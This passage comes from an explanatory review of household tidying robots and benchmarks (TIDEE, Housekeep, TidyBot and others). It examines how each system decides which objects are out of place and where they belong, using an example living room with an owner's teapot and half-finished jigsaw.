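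An object is therefore "in place" if a designer put it there and "out of place" if the researchers threw or dropped it. Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match the mess people make. In the example room, the detector should catch the jumper on the rug, because it looks much like a thrown object. But nobody lives in the training rooms, so every oddly placed object in them was thrown or dropped, and the detector has no examples of objects that somebody put somewhere odd for a reason.

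One part of the detector uses the image to predict what each object is, where it is in the picture and whether it is out of place. The other part uses a text description. As the agent explores, it records the objects it has seen and their 3D positions, and computes what supports each object, what is next to it and what is closest to it. It writes these relations as plain sentences, such as "The pillow is supported by the side table." BERT, a language model, turns the sentences into an embedding, which a small network classifies. The combined detector uses the image and the description together.

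Sarch and colleagues score the detectors by average precision, which is 100 if a detector finds every object of the type in question with no false alarms. The image part alone scored 37.2 for out-of-place objects, the description part alone 16.7 and the combination 38.9, under the stricter of their two rules for locating the object in the image. The combined detector scored 53.6 for objects that were in place.

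They then gave the description part the true position and category of every object, and its score rose from 16.7 to 85.2. So the relations between objects are nearly enough to spot a thrown object, if the robot can work them out correctly. This result is encouraging for the mug, but I would not extend it to the jigsaw, because its pieces have the same relations to each other as pieces knocked onto the floor.

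TIDEE does judge what to leave alone, at least in a basic form. Before it considers where an object belongs, it decides whether the object is out of place, which it learns from examples of objects in place and out of place. If the detector labels a teapot "in place", the robot leaves it alone. However, TIDEE learns what counts as "in place" only from rooms arranged by designers.

### Where TIDEE takes an object

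Once TIDEE has picked up an out-of-place object, it chooses a kind of receptacle using a graph memory, which Sarch and colleagues call the Memex. The Memex holds individual objects from 20 of the training rooms, linked by six relations: above, below, next to, supported by, aligned with and facing. Because the Memex stores each object's visual features, TIDEE can in principle distinguish between objects in the same category. For example, Sarch and colleagues note that tall lamps often stand on the floor and short ones on a bedside table.

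The system links this memory to a second graph, of the room the robot is in, and to a node for the object in its gripper. Information then passes along the links in several rounds. In each round, every node in the memory updates its list of numbers, h, from its neighbours' lists:

new hᵢ = σ( W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ / cᵢᵣ )

Here r runs over the types of relation and j over the objects that have relation r to object i. Each relation has its own learned weights, Wᵣ, so a neighbour that supports the object can count differently from one that stands beside it. W₀ holds the weights for the object's own list, cᵢᵣ keeps the sums to a reasonable size, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A similar update carries information from the memory and the current room to the object in the gripper. A classifier then turns that object's list into a probability for each kind of receptacle. It is trained to give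 a high probability to the kind that held the object in the designers' original room.

If the robot has already seen a receptacle of the chosen kind, it goes there. If not, a search network uses the 3D map built so far to mark likely spots on a floor plan. In a separate test of finding objects, the robot succeeded in 72.4% of searches with the network and 64.8% when it explored at random.

The robot sometimes fails to put an object down in the chosen spot, for instance because it gets stuck on the way. It then tries other receptacles, and after enough failed attempts it drops the object wherever it is and goes back to looking for mess. If the detector wrongly flagged the teapot as out of place, the robot could therefore leave it on the hall floor.

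People voting on destinations preferred TIDEE's placement to the messy position 92% of the time and to a random receptacle 65% of the time. They preferred it to the most common receptacle for the object's category only 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, so the graph memory adds fairly little to knowing where such objects usually go. They preferred it to the designers' original placement 34% of the time.

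### Changing the detector's mind about a clock

Owners disagree with simulator designers about where objects belong, so Sarch and colleagues tested whether adding a written example could correct the description-based detector. AI2-THOR's rooms often have alarm clocks on desks. In three test scenes with a clock on a desk, the detector gave probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 that the clock was out of place. After the researchers added the sentence "alarm clock is supported by desk" to the training data with the label "out of place", the probabilities rose to 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76.

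The correction's main advantage is that it needed no new pictures. However, it took 9,000 more rounds of training, on top of the 20,000 that had produced the detector, so it is still not nearly as simple as telling a robot what to change.

Sarch and colleagues repeated the test with nine other pairs, such as a laptop on a bed and a mug on a countertop, and the probability rose each time. Some of the starting values were oddly high. Before any correction, the detector gave an average probability of 0.56 that a pillow on a bed was out of place and 0.63 that a book on a desk was, although both are among the most common arrangements in AI2-THOR's houses. A robot that relied on this part of the detector alone might remove pillows from beds.

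All ten tests made the detector more likely to mark things for moving, but the teapot's owner needs a sentence that makes the robot leave something alone. The method should allow this, since Sarch and colleagues describe turning "I want my alarm clock on the bed stand" into an example of a clock in the right place. They report no test of it. "Teapot is supported by bookshelf", labelled "in place", would be a reasonable correction for this owner. "Jigsaw is supported by floor" would be a bad correction, because the robot would keep leaving jigsaws on the floor after she had finished the current one.

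### Language models that receive a list of things to move

Sarch and colleagues also tested HELPER-X on the same messy rooms. It uses GPT-4 to write a short program for the robot to run, without training GPT-4 on AI2-THOR's rooms. The prompt lists the out-of-place objects and the room's receptacles, and includes an instruction to handle the objects one by one and three worked examples.

TIDEE moved an average of 2.7 of the five objects that the researchers had displaced in each room, and the better version of HELPER-X moved 2.2. TIDEE also moved 0.3 objects per room that should have stayed, compared with 0.2 for HELPER-X. Roughly one in ten of each system's moves was therefore wrong, though the figures are too coarsely rounded to show which system had the lower error rate. HELPER-X needed fewer steps, about 334 compared with TIDEE's 438.

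The two systems differed more in where they put objects. On the score that compares the final room with AI2-THOR's usual arrangements, TIDEE closed about 35% of the distance between the messy room and the original, and HELPER-X about 17%. TIDEE had trained on the habits of AI2-THOR's designers, and the score measures agreement with them, so HELPER-X's language model could lose points for a sensible placement that the designers didn't use.

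Sarch and colleagues used TIDEE's detector, rather than GPT-4, to decide what to move because they found that spotting out-of-place objects depended heavily on vision. If the detector listed the jigsaw as out of place, they prompted GPT-4 to find somewhere to put it. A model that can see the image could in principle check the detector's choices, but this experiment didn't test that.

*RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the detection step and describes the key task in tidying as placing every object in a suitable container. Its benchmark has 500 photorealistic household scenes and 500 objects and containers. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes in both images and text, looks at the scene and writes a list of actions, each with an object and a container. The four possible actions are placing an object, tossing it, opening a container and closing one.

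The researchers listed the acceptable containers for each object based on material, function, safety and hygiene. Each scene has two to five containers, and the main score is the share of objects for which the model names an acceptable one. Their method averaged 92.7% without examples and 94.6% with two examples per container. TidyBot averaged 90.7% and 85.7%, although it did better in living rooms.

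Sun and colleagues also had a two-armed robot sort 12 real objects into three containers. After training on 50 real demonstrations, it put five of the 12 in an acceptable container. Adding 100 simulated demonstrations raised this to seven, according to their results table, and by then choosing the container was the easier part of the task.

A score of nearly 95% suggests that choosing among a few containers may be close to solved. But the benchmark counts any answer outside the list of containers as a mistake, so the model can only earn a point by choosing to move the jigsaw. The answer "leave it on the floor" would be scored the same as an unreadable one.

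### The same living room by memory and by appearance

Suppose one robot last saw the example home two weeks ago, when it was tidy, the jigsaw was in the cupboard and the friend hadn't yet left the scarf. A second robot has never been there but has learned from simulated rooms what tidy looks like. If both can see well, both should deal with the mug, the jumper, the remote control and the paperback. They would probably treat the other four objects like this:

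| Object to leave alone | Robot with a memory | Robot with a picture of tidy rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Cushion on the sofa | Leaves it, because it hasn't changed | Leaves it, because sofas have cushions |
| Teapot on the bookshelf | Leaves it, because it hasn't changed | Moves it to the kitchen |
| Friend's scarf on the side table | Has no earlier position to return it to | Moves it to a drawer |
| Jigsaw on the floor | Returns it to the cupboard | Moves it to a shelf or cupboard |

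A robot that tidies from memory is very good at preserving whatever arrangement was there before. It doesn't need to know why the owner keeps a teapot among her books, or even that it is a teapot. In one visit it records hundreds of such choices that she would never think to list, but it also records her oversights. If the paperback was already on the radiator two weeks ago, the robot will leave it there, and if she has since moved it to the shelf, the robot will put it back on the radiator.

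Everything she has changed on purpose since the visit looks like an error to the robot. Tests on RoomR can't reveal this weakness because the changes in RoomR are random. The robot leaves the scarf alone only because a method like the one from Trabucco and colleagues needs a pair of positions for each object, and the scarf has only one.

More frequent visits would help only somewhat, because the robot would record the owner's recent mess along with her recent choices. If it had updated its memory on Friday night, it would conclude that the jigsaw belongs on the floor, but if the mug was already beside the sofa by then, it would conclude that the mug belongs there too.

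A robot that has learned what tidy rooms look like can enter an unfamiliar house, find a mug on the floor and take it to the kitchen, however long the mug has been there. But it also treats an owner's unusual choices as mistakes. If it learned from AI2-THOR's simulated rooms, and the designers put no teapots on the shelves, it has no reason to treat a shelf as the right place for the owner's teapot.

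A designer could combine the two and let the robot move an object only if it has changed position and also looks out of place. The robot would then leave the teapot alone because it hasn't moved. It would also leave a lamp that the owner had shifted from one side table to another, since a lamp looks fine on either. It would miss some old mess, such as a paperback that has been on the radiator for a month, but it would still clear away the jigsaw, which has changed position since the last visit and looks like something that fell on the floor.

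## Housekeep: learning where most people keep things

TIDEE learned what a tidy room looks like from rooms that simulator designers had furnished. For Housekeep, Kant and colleagues asked 372 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, where household objects belong. They turned the answers, which cover each kind of object in each kind of room, into a standard of tidiness for whole houses.

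### What people voted on

Each annotator saw an object, a room and the receptacles in that room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen with a counter, table, cabinets and sink. The annotator dragged each receptacle into one of three columns: "correct" (after tidying), "misplaced" (before tidying) or "implausible", and ranked the receptacles in each of the first two columns from best to worst.

Kant and colleagues collected ten annotations for each of the 4,556 pairings of 268 kinds of object with 17 types of room. The work took 1,633 hours. Some pairings make little sense, such as a fork in a bathroom, and for those an annotator could mark every receptacle as implausible.

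Kant and colleagues told annotators to assume that every object was clean or fresh, so nobody voted on where a dirty mug belongs. Most people would presumably put a clean mug in a cabinet, so a robot that followed their votes might put the used mug from the example living room away with the clean ones. Nobody voted on a half-finished jigsaw either. The dataset has a "puzzle game" category, but annotators saw each object as a rotating picture on its own, with no sign of whether anyone was using it.

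The instructions also included toys scattered on a living-room carpet as an example of mess. A carpet is the closest thing to a floor among Housekeep's 32 kinds of receptacle. An annotator who had just read that example would probably label a puzzle on the carpet "misplaced".

### How far people agreed

Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

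κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two annotators put the same receptacle in the same column, and Pₑ is how often they would if they sorted at random but used each column as often as people did. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose annotators put 20% of receptacles under "correct", 30% under "misplaced" and 50% under "implausible". Pₑ is then 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.38. If two annotators agree on 63% of receptacles, kappa is about 0.4.

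On the usual scale, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair" and from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate". About 90% of the Housekeep data falls in these two ranges. With the invented shares above, two annotators with a kappa of 0.4 would still disagree about more than a third of receptacles.

The real agreement is also lower than these figures suggest, because Kant and colleagues calculated them using only the eight of every ten annotations that agreed best. They conclude that the data is a high-quality record of what the majority prefers. That is reasonable for the majority, but dropping the two least typical answers is most likely to exclude people who keep things in unusual places. The majority rule seems to use all ten annotations, since the paper describes it as six votes out of ten.

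People agreed most about where to keep sports equipment, tools and stationery, which tend to have one obvious place, such as the garage or a desk. They agreed least about fruit, medicine and packaged food. For example, some households keep crackers on the counter, while others keep them in a cabinet and would consider a box on the counter clutter.

### Six votes out of ten

Housekeep applies its majority rule to "misplaced" as well as to "correct", so with ten votes, either verdict takes at least six. Many placements get neither, as these invented votes show:

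| Placement | Correct | Misplaced | Implausible | Verdict | Can an episode start with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in a kitchen cabinet | 9 | 1 | 0 | Correct | Yes, as an object in place |
| Puzzle on the living-room carpet | 1 | 8 | 1 | Misplaced | Yes, as an object to move |
| Medicine on the kitchen counter | 5 | 4 | 1 | None | No |
| Teapot on a living-room shelf | 2 | 3 | 5 | None | No |

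The last column follows from how Kant and colleagues generate episodes, as described in their appendix. For each house, their program first removes every object that has no correct receptacle there. It then puts the objects to be tidied on receptacles with a "misplaced" majority and the others on receptacles with a "correct" majority. Finally, it checks that the robot can reach the objects in place and can move each misplaced one to a correct receptacle.

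Housekeep therefore never starts an object in a spot the annotators disagreed about, so it doesn't test whether a robot would leave the object there. Leaving an object alone matters most in these spots, because the owner may well have chosen them. If four people in ten think medicine on the counter is a mess and five think it's fine, a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has good reason to leave it there.

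Objects don't start in spots that most annotators call implausible either, which excludes another useful kind of case. Mugs often end up on carpets by accident, but a teapot among the books has usually been put there on purpose.

The robot can still end an episode with an object in a contested place if it puts the object there itself. If it puts medicine on the counter, where five of ten annotators say it belongs, the placement fails on object success, just as it would in the bathtub. The soft version of the score gives it 0.5, the share of annotators who approve.

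### Mugs for a robot that has never seen a vote on mugs

The benchmark uses 14 simulated houses, with eight for training, two for tuning and four for the final test. The robot trains on the votes for eight families of objects, including cutlery, cooking utensils and packaged food. The final test adds nine families whose votes it has not seen, including crockery, toys, stationery and fruit. The teapot is a training object, but mugs, remote controls, books, cushions and puzzles are unseen. To place a mug, the robot has to generalise from things like plates and saucepans.

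The simulator gives the baseline agent the category of everything in view, the receptacle each object is on and the room each receptacle is in, so the agent does not have to recognise objects from pixels. Much of the damage on RoomR came from poor recognition, but when the Housekeep baseline moves something it should have left alone, it has misjudged where the object belongs.

The agent alternates between exploring and tidying. To explore, it heads for the edges of the space it has seen, and after 16 steps it checks whether it has found anything to move. If so, it moves those objects in the order it found them. If not, it explores for another 16 steps. When the agent explored in longer bursts, it found more objects but had less time to tidy. With bursts of 512 steps, it discovered 80% of the misplaced objects, the most of any setting, but had the lowest object success.

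To decide where an object should go, the agent splits the problem in two:

P(receptacle, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(receptacle | object, room)

The room score measures how well a mug suits a kitchen compared with a bedroom. The receptacle score measures how well it suits the cabinet, the counter or the oven in that kitchen. The agent ranks the rooms first, then the acceptable receptacles within each room, and puts all the unacceptable ones at the end of the list. It takes the object to the highest-ranked receptacle it has found so far.

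Both scores start from embeddings produced by RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Kant and colleagues train a small network on top of them so that, for example, the embedding of "saucepan in kitchen" ends up close to that of the receptacle annotators ranked highest for it. The network can then score a new object using what it learned from objects with similar meanings.

They test the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if every correct option ranks above every incorrect one. These are the results for the unseen test objects:

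| Method | Choosing a receptacle within a room | Choosing a room |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the votes | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GloVe (older word embeddings), trained on the votes | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, no training on the votes | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Random order | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The table doesn't fully support Kant and colleagues' conclusion that language models capture common sense about the home. Without the annotators' votes, RoBERTa ranked both rooms and receptacles worse than a random order did. With the votes, it beat the much simpler GloVe embeddings by a modest margin on receptacles and not at all on rooms. Most of the useful knowledge came from the annotators, and the embeddings helped apply it to new objects. They helped little with rooms, where the score of 0.65 is only slightly better than random.

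### The threshold that decides what to move

If the score for an object's current receptacle is below a threshold, the agent treats the object as misplaced and looks for somewhere better to put it. Otherwise, it leaves the object alone.

The agent doesn't use the room score in this decision. That could be a weakness, because the agent may accept an object that is on the best surface in the wrong room. For example, it may accept a frying pan on a bathroom shelf if the shelf is the most sensible place for the pan in that room.

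Raising the threshold makes the agent move more objects. Suppose the eight objects in the example room have these invented scores for their current positions: mug 0.05, jumper 0.10, jigsaw 0.15, paperback 0.25, teapot 0.30, remote control 0.45, scarf 0.55 and cushion 0.95. The owner wants the robot to move only the mug, the jumper, the paperback and the remote control.

| Threshold | The robot moves | Misplaced objects missed | Wrong moves | F1 for "misplaced" | F1 for "in place" |
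|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Mug, jumper | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.28 | The same, plus jigsaw and paperback | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | The same, plus teapot and remote control | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | The same, plus scarf | 0 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Kant and colleagues try a range of thresholds on the validation episodes and keep the one with the highest F1, a common score for yes-or-no decisions:

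F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The best threshold depends on what counts as a hit. If the aim is to detect misplaced objects, a hit is a misplaced object that the robot moves, and the best threshold in the table is 0.50, at which the robot wrongly moves the owner's jigsaw. If the aim is to recognise objects that are in place, a hit is a well-placed object that the robot leaves alone, and the best threshold is 0.12, at which it leaves the jigsaw alone. The robot makes two mistakes at each of the three lower thresholds, so their F1 scores differ only because the kinds of mistake differ. Kant and colleagues write of marking receptacles as "correct", which suggests that they count well-placed objects as hits, but they don't say so explicitly.

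Neither version takes account of what a mistake costs. A designer could instead ask the owner how many overlooked mugs are as bad as one ruined jigsaw, and call that number w. The best threshold is then the one with the lowest value of

misplaced objects missed + w × wrong moves

In this example, 0.12 is the better choice for any w above 1. The owner would surely choose a much higher w for the jigsaw, though perhaps not for the cushion, so using one w for all objects is still crude.

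The table also uses the owner's wishes as the right answers, whereas the real tuning uses the majority's. The real tuning would therefore probably favor a threshold at which the robot clears the jigsaw away.

### How well the baseline tidied

Kant and colleagues tested the agent on 800 episodes with seen objects and 800 with unseen ones. To find out where it goes wrong, they also replaced parts of it with oracles, which always have the right answer. The oracle ranker uses the annotators' votes directly, and oracle exploration gives the agent a complete map of the house and everything in it.

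| Objects | Ranking | Exploration | Episode success | Object success | Soft object success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Oracle | Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Seen | Oracle | Real | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Seen | Learned | Oracle | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seen | Learned | Real | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Unseen | Oracle | Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
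| Unseen | Oracle | Real | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Unseen | Learned | Oracle | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Unseen | Learned | Real | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Among the objects that counted towards its score, the full baseline left 30% of the seen ones and 23% of the unseen ones in a correct place. It got the whole house right in about 1% of episodes. Errors in judging where objects belong reduced its success more than incomplete exploration did. On seen objects, replacing only the oracle ranker with the learned one lowered object success from 1.00 to 0.44, while replacing only the oracle exploration lowered it to 0.64.

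Because the annotators disagree, even a perfect agent reaches only about 0.65 on soft object success, just above the 0.6 a placement needs to count as correct. If every placement had ten votes, an average of 0.65 would mean that at least about half of the perfect agent's placements had the minimum of six. In a house chosen at random, the owner would disagree with roughly one in three of its "correct" placements.

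The baseline's failures, however, were often not absurd, and some would suit some households. If its successful placements of seen objects had the same average support of 0.65, the objects it failed on ended up in places that about 28% of annotators approved of.

Kant and colleagues attribute the very low episode success to compounding errors. An episode needs about four rearrangements. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all four succeed with probability p⁴. They put p at 46% for the learned ranker with oracle exploration, and get 0.46⁴ ≈ 0.045. Their table gives an object success of 0.44 for that row, and 0.46 is the soft score beside it. The slip makes little difference, since 0.44⁴ ≈ 0.037 and both results round to the 0.04 in the table. (They also put the loss from real exploration at 47%, where the table shows 36%.)

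The formula is less accurate when exploration is the problem. With the oracle ranker and real exploration, an object success of 0.64 predicts an episode success of 0.17, but the agent achieved 0.35, probably because its failures were not independent. A robot that never reaches the bathroom misses everything in it, so some episodes have many failures and others have none. The formula also leaves out objects that were in place from the start, although an episode also fails if the robot moves one of them to a bad spot.

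### Wrong moves and missed objects from the same agent

None of these scores counts wrong moves directly, though efficiency comes closest. The table seems to use the appendix's definition of efficiency, which averages over the objects the agent handled, because the oracle ranker scores exactly 1.00 even when it leaves a third of the work undone. Under that definition, an object that was already in place scores zero if the agent handles it, wherever it ends up, and a misplaced object scores zero if it ends up somewhere incorrect.

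With perfect exploration, the learned ranker had an efficiency of 0.57 on seen objects, so it lost 43% of the possible credit on objects it chose to pick up. It could have gotten that score by moving many well-placed objects or none. Suppose an episode has four misplaced objects and the agent handles each object it picks up only once. An agent with an efficiency of 0.57 and an object success of 0.44 could have picked up only misplaced objects and put over 40% of those in bad places. It could also have put every misplaced object it picked up in a good place, but moved about two well-placed objects per episode to bad ones.

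Kant and colleagues plotted what the agent was doing at each moment in 75 randomly chosen episodes from two of the test houses. In some episodes in the larger, eight-room house, the agent rearranged several objects without ever discovering a misplaced one, so everything it moved was already in the right place. Kant and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The opposite failure was common in the same house. In about a quarter of the episodes, the agent explored until time ran out and never moved anything, although it had seen every misplaced object by about the halfway point. It left them there because it had wrongly scored their positions as acceptable, though to someone watching this would look like restraint.

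Both failures came from an agent with a single threshold. Raising it would get the idle agent to act but would also cause more wrong moves in the other episodes, and lowering it would do the reverse. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires scores that better separate objects that are in place from objects that aren't. Such scores would bring the agent closer to the majority's opinion, which would not help with the jigsaw.

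### Newer language models on the same votes

In *CLIPGraphs*, Agrawal, Arora and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3, which is larger and newer than RoBERTa, would choose the same rooms for objects as the annotators. For each of the 268 kinds of object, they counted the room containing the annotators' favourite receptacle as correct. GPT-3 ranked that room first for 52% of objects and in its top three for 76%. A network that they trained on the annotators' votes, using pictures of the objects, ranked it first for 76%. The comparison favours the network, because it was trained on votes for all 268 kinds of object and tested only on new pictures of them.

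*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) used Housekeep's votes to test four much stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano). Each question named an object and offered eight receptacles, and the right answer was the kind that annotators had accepted most often for that object. With no information about preferences, the models averaged 28.0% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

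The questions are hard even for models of this strength, because each one included, besides the right answer, between one and four other receptacles that annotators had also accepted, and these scored nothing. A model that could spot every acceptable receptacle but didn't know which was the most popular would be right between 20% and 50% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with good common sense about where things can go. The models had trouble picking the favourite from several reasonable places, and a language model has little basis for that choice until someone tells it about the household.

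The questions also used wording such as "Where should the object be stored?", so a model had no way to answer that the object should stay where it was. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) separates the two judgements more cleanly. Its benchmark of eight simulated houses has one test for detecting misplaced objects and another for ranking the places they could go.

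In full Housekeep episodes, a language model has to judge both which objects are misplaced and where they belong. In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) ran three existing planning methods, SayCan, SayPlan and LLM-Planner, with GPT-3.5 making the decisions. They prompted the model to put misplaced objects on correct receptacles, without specifying which objects were misplaced. The score was the net increase in correctly placed objects divided by the number of objects misplaced at the start.

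Unlike object success, this score falls below zero if the robot does more harm than good. Moving a mug from one bad place to another doesn't change the score, so an episode can only go negative if the robot moves well-placed objects somewhere wrong. Han and colleagues report that this happened often, because the planners had trouble telling which objects were misplaced. Across four houses with two sets of tasks each, the three methods averaged between −30% and +5%. A robot that stood still would have scored 0, which is better than these planners did in 20 of the 24 comparisons. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and newer models may well do better.

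## TidyBot: turning a few examples into rules

A robot trained on where most people put things cannot predict that one owner keeps her teapot among her books. TidyBot, the system from Wu and colleagues, can learn this from the owner because it turns her example placements into a written rule. It then applies the rule to objects that were not in the examples, without further training.

### From examples to a rule

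The system presents the user's examples to the language model as Python code. For the example of light and dark clothes, the prompt ends roughly like this:

```
objects = ["black shirt", "yellow shirt", "white socks", "dark purple shirt"]
receptacles = ["closet", "drawer"]
pick_and_place("black shirt", "closet")
pick_and_place("yellow shirt", "drawer")
pick_and_place("white socks", "drawer")
pick_and_place("dark purple shirt", "closet")
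# Summary:
```

Wu and colleagues use code because language models train on a lot of it and because a program can easily read an answer in this form. In Python, programmers explain their code in comments, which begin with #. The last line is an unfinished comment, so the natural way to complete it is to describe the pattern in the commands above it. The model completes it with "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet."

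A second prompt begins with that sentence and lists new objects: black socks, navy socks, a white shirt and a beige shirt. The model writes a command for each one, sending the socks to the closet and the shirts to the drawer. This prompt leaves out the four original placements, so the model can't use any detail that the summary omits.

The user can also give examples of which objects the robot should place and which it should toss. The robot places an object by dropping it from just above the receptacle, and tosses it by swinging its arm and letting go. If the examples show shirts being placed and socks being tossed, the model turns them into a rule in the same way.

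### From a rule to a moving robot

To get labels for CLIP, the language model lists the categories in its own summary, here light-coloured and dark-coloured clothing. The robot then repeats five steps:

1. An overhead camera photographs the room, and an object detector called ViLD finds the nearest object on the floor.
2. The robot drives to the object and takes a close-up.
3. CLIP picks the category that best matches the close-up.
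4. The language model's rules give the receptacle for that category, and whether to place or toss.
5. The robot picks the object up, takes it to the receptacle, and places or tosses it.

It stops when the detector finds nothing more on the floor.

Because the summary uses broad categories, CLIP has only two to five labels to choose from. It picked the right label for 95.5% of 222 close-ups from the robot's trials. Its accuracy fell to 70.7% when Wu and colleagues instead gave it the names of all the objects in the scene, and to 52.3% when they gave it the names of every object from every scene.

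The TidyBot paper also tested two object detectors in place of CLIP. Both did worse, partly because they sometimes found no object in the picture, whereas CLIP always gives an answer. Every object in these trials had somewhere to go, so always answering could only help.

### How well the rules carried over to new objects

To test the rules without a robot, Wu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 96 scenarios, 24 each for living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, and each receptacle has two example placements and two more to predict. That makes 672 placements of seen objects and 672 of unseen ones. Most scenarios sort objects by category, such as clothes and toys, but some sort by an attribute like material, or by function, as with winter and summer clothes.

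These are the results for unseen objects, where random guessing would get roughly 30%:

| Method | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| Summary written by a person | 97.5% |
| Summary written by the language model | 91.2% |
| CLIP embeddings | 83.7% |
| Examples without a summary | 78.5% |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 77.8% |
| WordNet | 67.5% |
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |

The commonsense method gave the language model the objects and receptacles but no examples. Its placements were sensible but often didn't match the user's preferences. The embedding methods put each new object where the most similar example went, and the WordNet method did the same using a hand-built map of how words relate.

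The comparison between 91.2% and 78.5% is the main evidence for summarizing, because the model had the same examples in both cases. The clothes example suggests why the summary helps. Without one, the model put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, apparently sorting by type of garment even though the user had put a yellow shirt in the drawer. Writing the rule first makes the model find one pattern that fits all the examples before it places anything. Wu and colleagues connect this to the finding that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

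Copying the most similar example can go wrong in the same way. Black socks are probably more like white socks than like a black shirt, so this method would put them in the drawer with the white socks. A similarity score can't reflect that this user cares about colour.

The summaries also fail in two common ways. Sometimes the model just lists the examples, as in "put yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer", which gives no rule for a beige shirt. Sometimes it merges receptacles, so the top and bottom drawers both become "drawers" and the robot has no way to choose between them.

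The language model misplaced 8.8% of unseen objects when it used its own summaries but only 2.5% when it used summaries written by a person. This suggests that about seven in ten of its mistakes came from writing the summaries and the rest from applying them.

It also misplaced 8.2% of the seen objects, even though the user had said where each one goes. The summary could lose an explicit instruction, such as the one about the teapot. A designer could fix most of these errors by having the robot check the original examples before it uses the rule.

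### What 40 people preferred

Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare the summaries with CLIP embeddings, the strongest rival method. Each participant saw 24 scenarios, each showing a user's examples and two placements of the new objects, and chose the placement that better fitted the examples. Across 960 judgements, people preferred the summary method 46.9% of the time and the embeddings 19.1% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

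The gap was widest, 60.0% to 11.2%, in scenarios that required sorting by function. Relying on embeddings could lead to glaring mistakes there, such as storing dress trousers with sweatpants.

The study supports the benchmark's answers, because people who had a preference usually chose the method that matched those answers more closely. But the participants judged how well a placement fitted a stranger's examples, not whether they would want it at home. Both options also put every object away, so participants could not say that an object should have stayed where it was.

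### 240 objects on a real floor

For the robot trials, Wu and colleagues set up eight scenes with ten objects each and ran each scene three times. The robot put 85.0% of the 240 objects in the right receptacle, taking 15 to 20 seconds per object. The losses came at three stages, and the counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Stage | Success rate | Objects still on course |
|---|---|---|
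| The overhead camera finds the object | 92.5% | 222 |
| CLIP picks the right category | 95.5% | 212 |
| The language model picks the receptacle and the action | 100% | 212 |
| The robot carries out the action | 96.2% | 204 |

The overall rate is the product of the stages: 0.925 × 0.955 × 1.00 × 0.962 ≈ 0.850. (Wu and colleagues describe the 96.2% as a share of all the objects the camera found, but no whole number out of 222 gives that figure. It does match 204 out of 212, so it is probably the share of correctly classified objects.)

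Choosing the receptacle was easy once the robot had identified the kind of object. The scenes were simple in other ways too, since Wu and colleagues had entered the receptacles' locations in advance and the robot tracked its position using printed markers and overhead cameras.

The 85% success rate counts all failures equally, but they would matter differently at home. The camera missed 18 objects, which an owner would find where she had left them. She might have to search for the roughly ten others that CLIP misclassified.

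### Newer language models

Most of these results come from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from late 2022. Nobody can repeat them exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set a deadline of 4 January 2024 for developers to switch to another model.

Wu and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered. On unseen objects, the earlier text-davinci-002 scored 75.7%, 15 points below the later version, because it more often listed the examples instead of finding a rule. Google's PaLM also scored 75.7% with summaries, although it was slightly better at common-sense placements of unseen objects.

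Later tests on the same benchmark each use a modified version of the method. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and treats the examples as part of its description of the room. It scored 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for TidyBot when every object counts equally.

Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, tested only the second step, in which a model applies instructions a person has written. The best of their open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.82 on unseen objects, and 0.95 after extra training on arranging coloured shapes on a grid. Several other models scored zero, probably because they didn't answer in the required format.

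Today's strongest models are far more capable than these and should write better summaries. Many also reason in writing before they answer, so a separate summary may add less accuracy than it did in 2023. But the old model already reached 97.5% when a person wrote the summary, so there is little room for improvement on this benchmark. A higher score also wouldn't show that a robot had learned to leave things alone, because every object in the benchmark belongs in one of the listed receptacles.

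### The jigsaw under a clothes-only rule

Suppose the owner of the example living room has given TidyBot only the four clothing placements, so its rule covers only light and dark clothes.

If the robot finds a pale jumper on the floor, it takes it to the drawer, where the owner wants it. It will probably put a white mug there too, because its image classifier, CLIP, has to label the mug as either light-coloured or dark-coloured clothing. Wu and colleagues noticed that a label like "white socks" can match anything that looks white.

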